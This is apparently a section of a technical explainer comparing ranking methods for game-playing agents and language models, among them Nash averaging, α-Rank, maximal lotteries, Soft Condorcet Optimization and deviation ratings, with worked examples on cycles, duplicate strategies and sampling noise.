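Balduzzi and colleagues introduced Nash averaging in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. Like Nash clustering, it finds an equilibrium of the game in which each player picks a strategy from the table, and uses the maximum-entropy (most even) equilibrium if there are several. It scores each strategy by its average payoff against this equilibrium mix. The original version measures results in log-odds, but the steps are the same for payoffs.

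When c is below 0.6, A beats both other strategies, so the equilibrium is A alone and each strategy's score is its result against A. Above 0.6, C beats A and the equilibrium mixes all three, with each strategy's share proportional to the margin between the other two. At c = 0.7, the shares of A, B and C are in the ratio 1 : 0.1 : 1.

| c | Shares of A, B and C in the mix | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
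|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.476, 0.048, 0.476 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the row for c = 0.5, Nash averaging scores C higher than B, even though the three strategies have a perfect order and B beats C by 0.8. This is because only results against A count, and C loses to A by less than B does. The same happens for every c between 0.15 and 0.6, so Nash averaging, like Elo, can misrank a transitive set even with unlimited data.

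Its main advantage is that adding copies of a strategy doesn't change the scores. If someone enters a second copy of A at c = 0.7, the equilibrium still gives A a total weight of 47.6%, which the maximum-entropy rule splits equally between the two copies. B and C face the same mix of play as before, so their scores stay the same. A copy of a strategy outside the mix gets no weight. Twenty copies of A put C first by average return, but with this method all three strategies remain tied.

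This property can fail when strategies tie exactly, although Balduzzi and colleagues state it without exceptions. At c = 0.6, A and C tie, and any mix of the two with at least as much A as C is an equilibrium. The most even mix is half A and half C, so B scores 0. If a second copy of A is added, the most even mix is a third each of C and the two copies of A, and B's score falls to 0.9 × 1/3 − 0.9 × 2/3 = −0.3.

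### A large jump from a small change

The more serious objection to Nash averaging is that a small change in one margin can change the scores sharply. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each by a margin of 0.9. If A also beats C by 0.01, the equilibrium is A alone and B scores −0.9. If C instead beats A by 0.01, the equilibrium mixes all three strategies and B scores 0. B's score changes this much even though only A's win rate against C has changed, from 50.5% to 49.5%. By the sample-size formula, it takes about 38,000 games between A and C to distinguish either 0.01 margin from zero.

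Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge such jumps but prove a weaker kind of continuity, in which an equilibrium mix for one table is nearly an equilibrium for any table close to it. In the example, a player who keeps using A after the change loses at most 0.01 per game, so the old mix is still a good strategy even though B's old score is now badly wrong.

Changing the set of players can also have a large effect. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot and colleagues took the scores of eight programs on 54 Atari video games and applied a version of Nash averaging in which an opponent picks the tasks. The equilibrium used only four of the games. After they added a human player and a program that moves at random, the equilibrium again used four games, but only one of the original four was among them.

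NashEval, a method by Ma and colleagues, prevents the jump by penalizing each player slightly for concentrating on a few strategies. The equilibrium is then unique and changes gradually with the payoffs. In the example above, suppose the penalty is 0.05 times the sum of the squared shares. When A's margin over C changes from 0.01 to −0.01, B's score against the mix changes only from about −0.09 to −0.05.

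The penalty removes the protection against copies. Splitting A's share between two copies lowers the sum of squares, so the penalised equilibrium plays A more often. With A ahead of C by 0.01, adding a second copy of A lowers B's score from −0.09 to −0.42. Balduzzi and colleagues had already noted that a smoother approximation to equilibrium is no longer invariant to copies.

Ma and colleagues designed NashEval for evaluations that depend on context, such as choosing a language model for a particular prompt, task or group of users. It uses past comparisons to estimate a payoff table for each context. A second model then learns to predict the equilibrium mix directly from the context, and every AI model with a positive share of that mix counts as a winner in that context. People usually compare only a few AI models for any one prompt, so the method also corrects for which comparisons were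 made.

### Why a tie or a mixture can be the right answer

At c = 0.7, any strict order of A, B and C contradicts at least one of the three results. The tie under Nash averaging means that all three do equally well against a mix that no strategy in the table can beat.

A player can also use the mix as a strategy by drawing A, B or C at random before each game. It breaks even against all three, whereas A can lose 0.1 per game and B and C can each lose 1. In three-card poker, an equal mix of N, B and C is the equilibrium strategy, which is safer than any of the three alone.

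A, B and C tie, but A is far safer than B or C if one of them has to play every game alone. A developer who can release only one model therefore needs another criterion, such as each model's largest loss, cost or results against the expected opponents.

Voting theory offers a second argument for mixtures. Lanctot and colleagues treat each task or game as a voter that ranks the players, and then apply a voting rule. They discuss two reasonable requirements for such a rule. A player who beats each of the others in a majority of votes (the Condorcet winner) should come first, and if two separate groups of voters agree on a winner, combining the groups should not change it. No deterministic rule can meet both requirements, but a rule that returns probabilities can.

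That rule is called maximal lotteries. For each pair of players, it subtracts the number of votes that put the second above the first from the number that put the first above the second. It treats these margins as a payoff table and returns the equilibrium mix. At c = 0.7, with the same number of games for each pairing, the mix is again 0.476, 0.048 and 0.476. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the players in the mix and repeat with the rest, much as in Nash clustering. At c = 0.5, this ranks A, B and C in the correct order, which Nash averaging does not.

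Votes leave out the size of a win, which is a drawback in poker. But they need no common scale, so an evaluator can combine chips won at poker with results at Connect Four. *Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) uses voting to define an equilibrium for players who can rank their options but can't put numbers on them. A voting rule picks the best response. Suppose an opponent plays rock 25% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 45%. Each move contributes a ballot that ranks the possible replies, weighted by how often the opponent makes it. Giving two points for first place and one for second makes rock the best response. The paper applies the idea to Atari-playing programs, among other cases, but finding such an equilibrium can be much harder than solving a zero-sum game.

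### α-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, score strategies by how long they would last in a simulated process of evolution. For a symmetric two-player game, it works as follows:

1. Start with a population of m players who all use the same strategy.
2. Switch one of them to another strategy at random.
3. Let the players copy one another, favouring strategies that earn more, until the new strategy has taken over or died out.
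4. Repeat, and score each strategy by the share of time the population spends on it in the long run.

Nobody has to run the simulation, because there is a formula for the chance that the newcomer takes over. If d is the newcomer's payoff minus the old strategy's payoff when the two meet, the chance is

(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd))

or 1/m if d is zero. The number α sets how strongly players favour the higher payoff. It can decide whether a cycle looks like a clear ranking or a tie, as these scores for c = 0.7 and a population of 50 show.

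| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| 10 | 37% | 32% | 32% |
| 100 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

When α is small, A lasts longest because C has only a slight advantage over A and rarely replaces it. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing. At that point the margins no longer matter, so C's 55% win rate against A counts as much as B's certain win against C. The scores then also jump at c = 0.6, from 100% for A to a third for each strategy.

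Adding a copy of a strategy changes the scores even though no payoff changes. At c = 0.7 and a large α, A, B and C tie, but with a second copy of A, C gets 40%, while B and each copy of A get 20%. Two strategies can now replace B, so the population leaves B twice as fast, but it stays with C for as long as before.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Soft Condorcet Optimization gives each player one number, like Elo, but chooses the numbers differently. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. Each comparison in which a finished above b adds a cost of

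1 / (1 + e^((r_a − r_b)/τ))

where r_a and r_b are the ratings and τ sets how sharply the cost changes. The cost is close to 0 if a's rating is far above b's and close to 1 if it is far below. No single comparison can cost more than 1, whereas the cost of a badly wrong prediction in an Elo fit has no upper limit.

In the paper's example, two votes rank the players A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two, which makes it the Condorcet winner. But A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C wins only six, so Elo puts A first, while the new method puts C first. Lanctot and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner always gets the top rating when the total cost is at its minimum. The same therefore holds for the player in the earlier case who won 55% of games against each of two opponents but had a lower Elo rating than one of them.

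The standard fitting procedure adjusts the ratings in small steps and can stop before reaching the minimum. In tests on thousands of real sets of votes, it put the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of cases with up to 500 candidates, but in only 56% of cases with more than 500.

On a cycle, the method still produces a strict order. At c = 0.7, with one game per pairing, the order A, B, C contradicts an average of 0.55 results, and the next best orders contradict 1.45. The method therefore ranks A first even though C beats A. In rock-paper-scissors, three orders are equally good, and the starting ratings or chance determine which one the method produces. Someone who sees only the ratings can't tell that there was a cycle. Copies of a strategy can also change which order is best. With more than ten copies of A at c = 0.7, the order C, A, B contradicts fewer results than A, B, C.

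*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz et al., 2026) used language models to write and revise search algorithms for playing games, then compared these algorithms with 15 established ones in more than 400 game environments. It scored the tournaments with α-Rank and produced overall ratings with Soft Condorcet Optimization, because the games had different scoring scales and could contain cycles.

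One of the new algorithms ranked first in all four groups of tests. The researchers had picked it as the most consistent of several runs, so a typical run would probably do worse. The 15 established algorithms are all variants of Monte Carlo tree search, and α-Rank is sensitive to copies, so a different selection of these algorithms might have changed the ratings.

### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games, which excludes six-player poker and bargaining. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends its protection against copies to games with any number of players and any payoffs. The method uses probability distributions over all the players' combined choices. For each strategy, it calculates how much a player would gain by always using that strategy instead of following the distribution. It chooses the distribution that minimizes the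 largest gain, fixes the ratings of the strategies with that gain, and repeats for the rest.

A copy of a strategy offers the same gain as the original, so it adds no new condition and every rating stays the same. This holds even for the exact tie that caused problems for Nash averaging. At c = 0.6, B's deviation rating is −0.9 however many copies of A there are. When a two-player zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, deviation ratings differ from Nash averages only by a constant, so they jump in the same way.

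Marris and colleagues applied the method to language models' results on the 18 tasks of LiveBench, using data from August 2024. In their three-player game, two players choose models and the third chooses a task, earning more when the models' scores are further apart. Four models tied for first place: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each had a different strength. Claude, for example, stood out at generating code, and Gemini at summarising. Elo put these models in a strict order, but that order depended on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark included.

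### Several numbers per player

The methods so far reduce the table to a ranking or a mix. To predict who will win a particular game, an evaluator can keep the Elo rating and add two numbers that place each player in a disc game. In three-card poker, the disc is enough without the Elo rating. C loses 1/6 to N and wins 1/6 from B. These two results fix C's position on the disc, from which the evaluator can correctly predict that C will beat D by 1/3.

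Balduzzi and colleagues tried this extension, which they call multidimensional Elo, on eight Go programs. Three of them formed a cycle: a version of AlphaGo with a value network, a version with a policy network, and a program called Zen. (A value network estimates who is winning, and a policy network suggests moves.)

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers |
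|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Value network against Zen | 40% | 58% | 46% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while the extended model predicted all three correctly. However, the extended model appears to have been fitted to these same win rates, and a model with more numbers per player will nearly always fit its own data better. A stronger test would check the model's predictions for games that were not used to fit it.

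### How the methods compare

The table below uses c = 0.7 for the cycle and assumes equally many games per pairing.

| Method | Input | Output on the cycle | Effect of copying A | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash averaging | Payoff for every pairing | All three tie at 0 | None, unless an exact tie leaves several equilibria | Solving one zero-sum game |
| α-Rank | Payoff for every pairing | A third each when α is large | One extra copy puts C first | Trying several values of α; the number of states multiplies with each added player |
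| Maximal lotteries | Vote margin for every pairing | Shares of 0.476, 0.048 and 0.476 | The copies divide A's share | Solving one zero-sum game for each level of the ranking |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | Any set of comparisons | The order A, B, C | More than ten copies put C first | Repeated small adjustments, which may miss the best ratings |
| Deviation ratings | Payoffs for every combination of choices | All three tie at 0 | None | At most one linear program per strategy of each player |
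| Multidimensional Elo | Win rates or individual games | A prediction for each pairing | Can change the fit | More numbers to estimate, so more games |

The work needed to rank strategies grows quickly with the number of players. If any of ten programs can play in each seat of a six-player poker game, there are a million combinations. Both α-Rank and deviation ratings have to account for all of them, unless the game's symmetry allows a shortcut.

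### The case for Elo

Elo is easy to calculate, can update after a single game, and predicts a win rate for any two players, even if they have never met. It also needs less data than methods that use the whole payoff table. Suppose there are 39 equally good players, each pair plays 20 games, and a win scores +1 and a loss −1. Each player's average score then comes from 760 games and has a standard error of about 0.04, while each entry in the payoff table comes from 20 games and has a standard error of about 0.22.

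Errors of that size can easily create false cycles. A player who wins 55% of games against an opponent will be behind after 20 games about a quarter of the time. In a table like the one with the jump, such an error would be enough for Nash averaging to move B from far behind into a tie for first. If real cycles are rare, as they seem to be among the language models that play chess on Game Arena, Elo's simplifying assumption does less harm than the noise does.

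*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these methods. In each of 10,000 rounds, a method received two programs' scores on one task and then ranked all eight programs. The table shows the share of pairs of programs that each method ranked in the wrong order, averaged over all rounds.

| Method | Simulated tasks | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2% | 26.0% |
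| Elo | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Maximal lotteries | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Nash averaging | 8.8% | 10.6% |

Elo was reliable on both kinds of data, but the tests favored some methods over others. Each simulated task ranked the programs in a noisy version of one true order, which suits methods that assume such an order exists. For Atari, the researchers defined the correct ranking as the one that disagrees least with the individual games, which is the ranking Soft Condorcet Optimization is designed to find. Nash averaging did badly because its opponent chose tasks whose rankings could be far from the correct one. This problem doesn't arise when programs play each other directly.

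Lanctot and colleagues tested ranking methods on 31,049 online games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation, among 52,958 human players. Nash averaging and maximal lotteries would have needed too much computation with so many players. The researchers fitted rankings to most of the games and used them to predict the finishing order in the rest. Guessing would put 10.5 of the 21 pairs of players in each game in the wrong order on average. Elo averaged 8.34 wrong pairs, and Soft Condorcet Optimization averaged 8.10, or 8.05 with a different loss function.

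Even this small advantage may be slightly overstated. The errors of Soft Condorcet Optimization began to rise again after some fitting, and the reported figures are the lowest errors it reached on the test games. An evaluator making real predictions would have to decide when to stop fitting without seeing those results.
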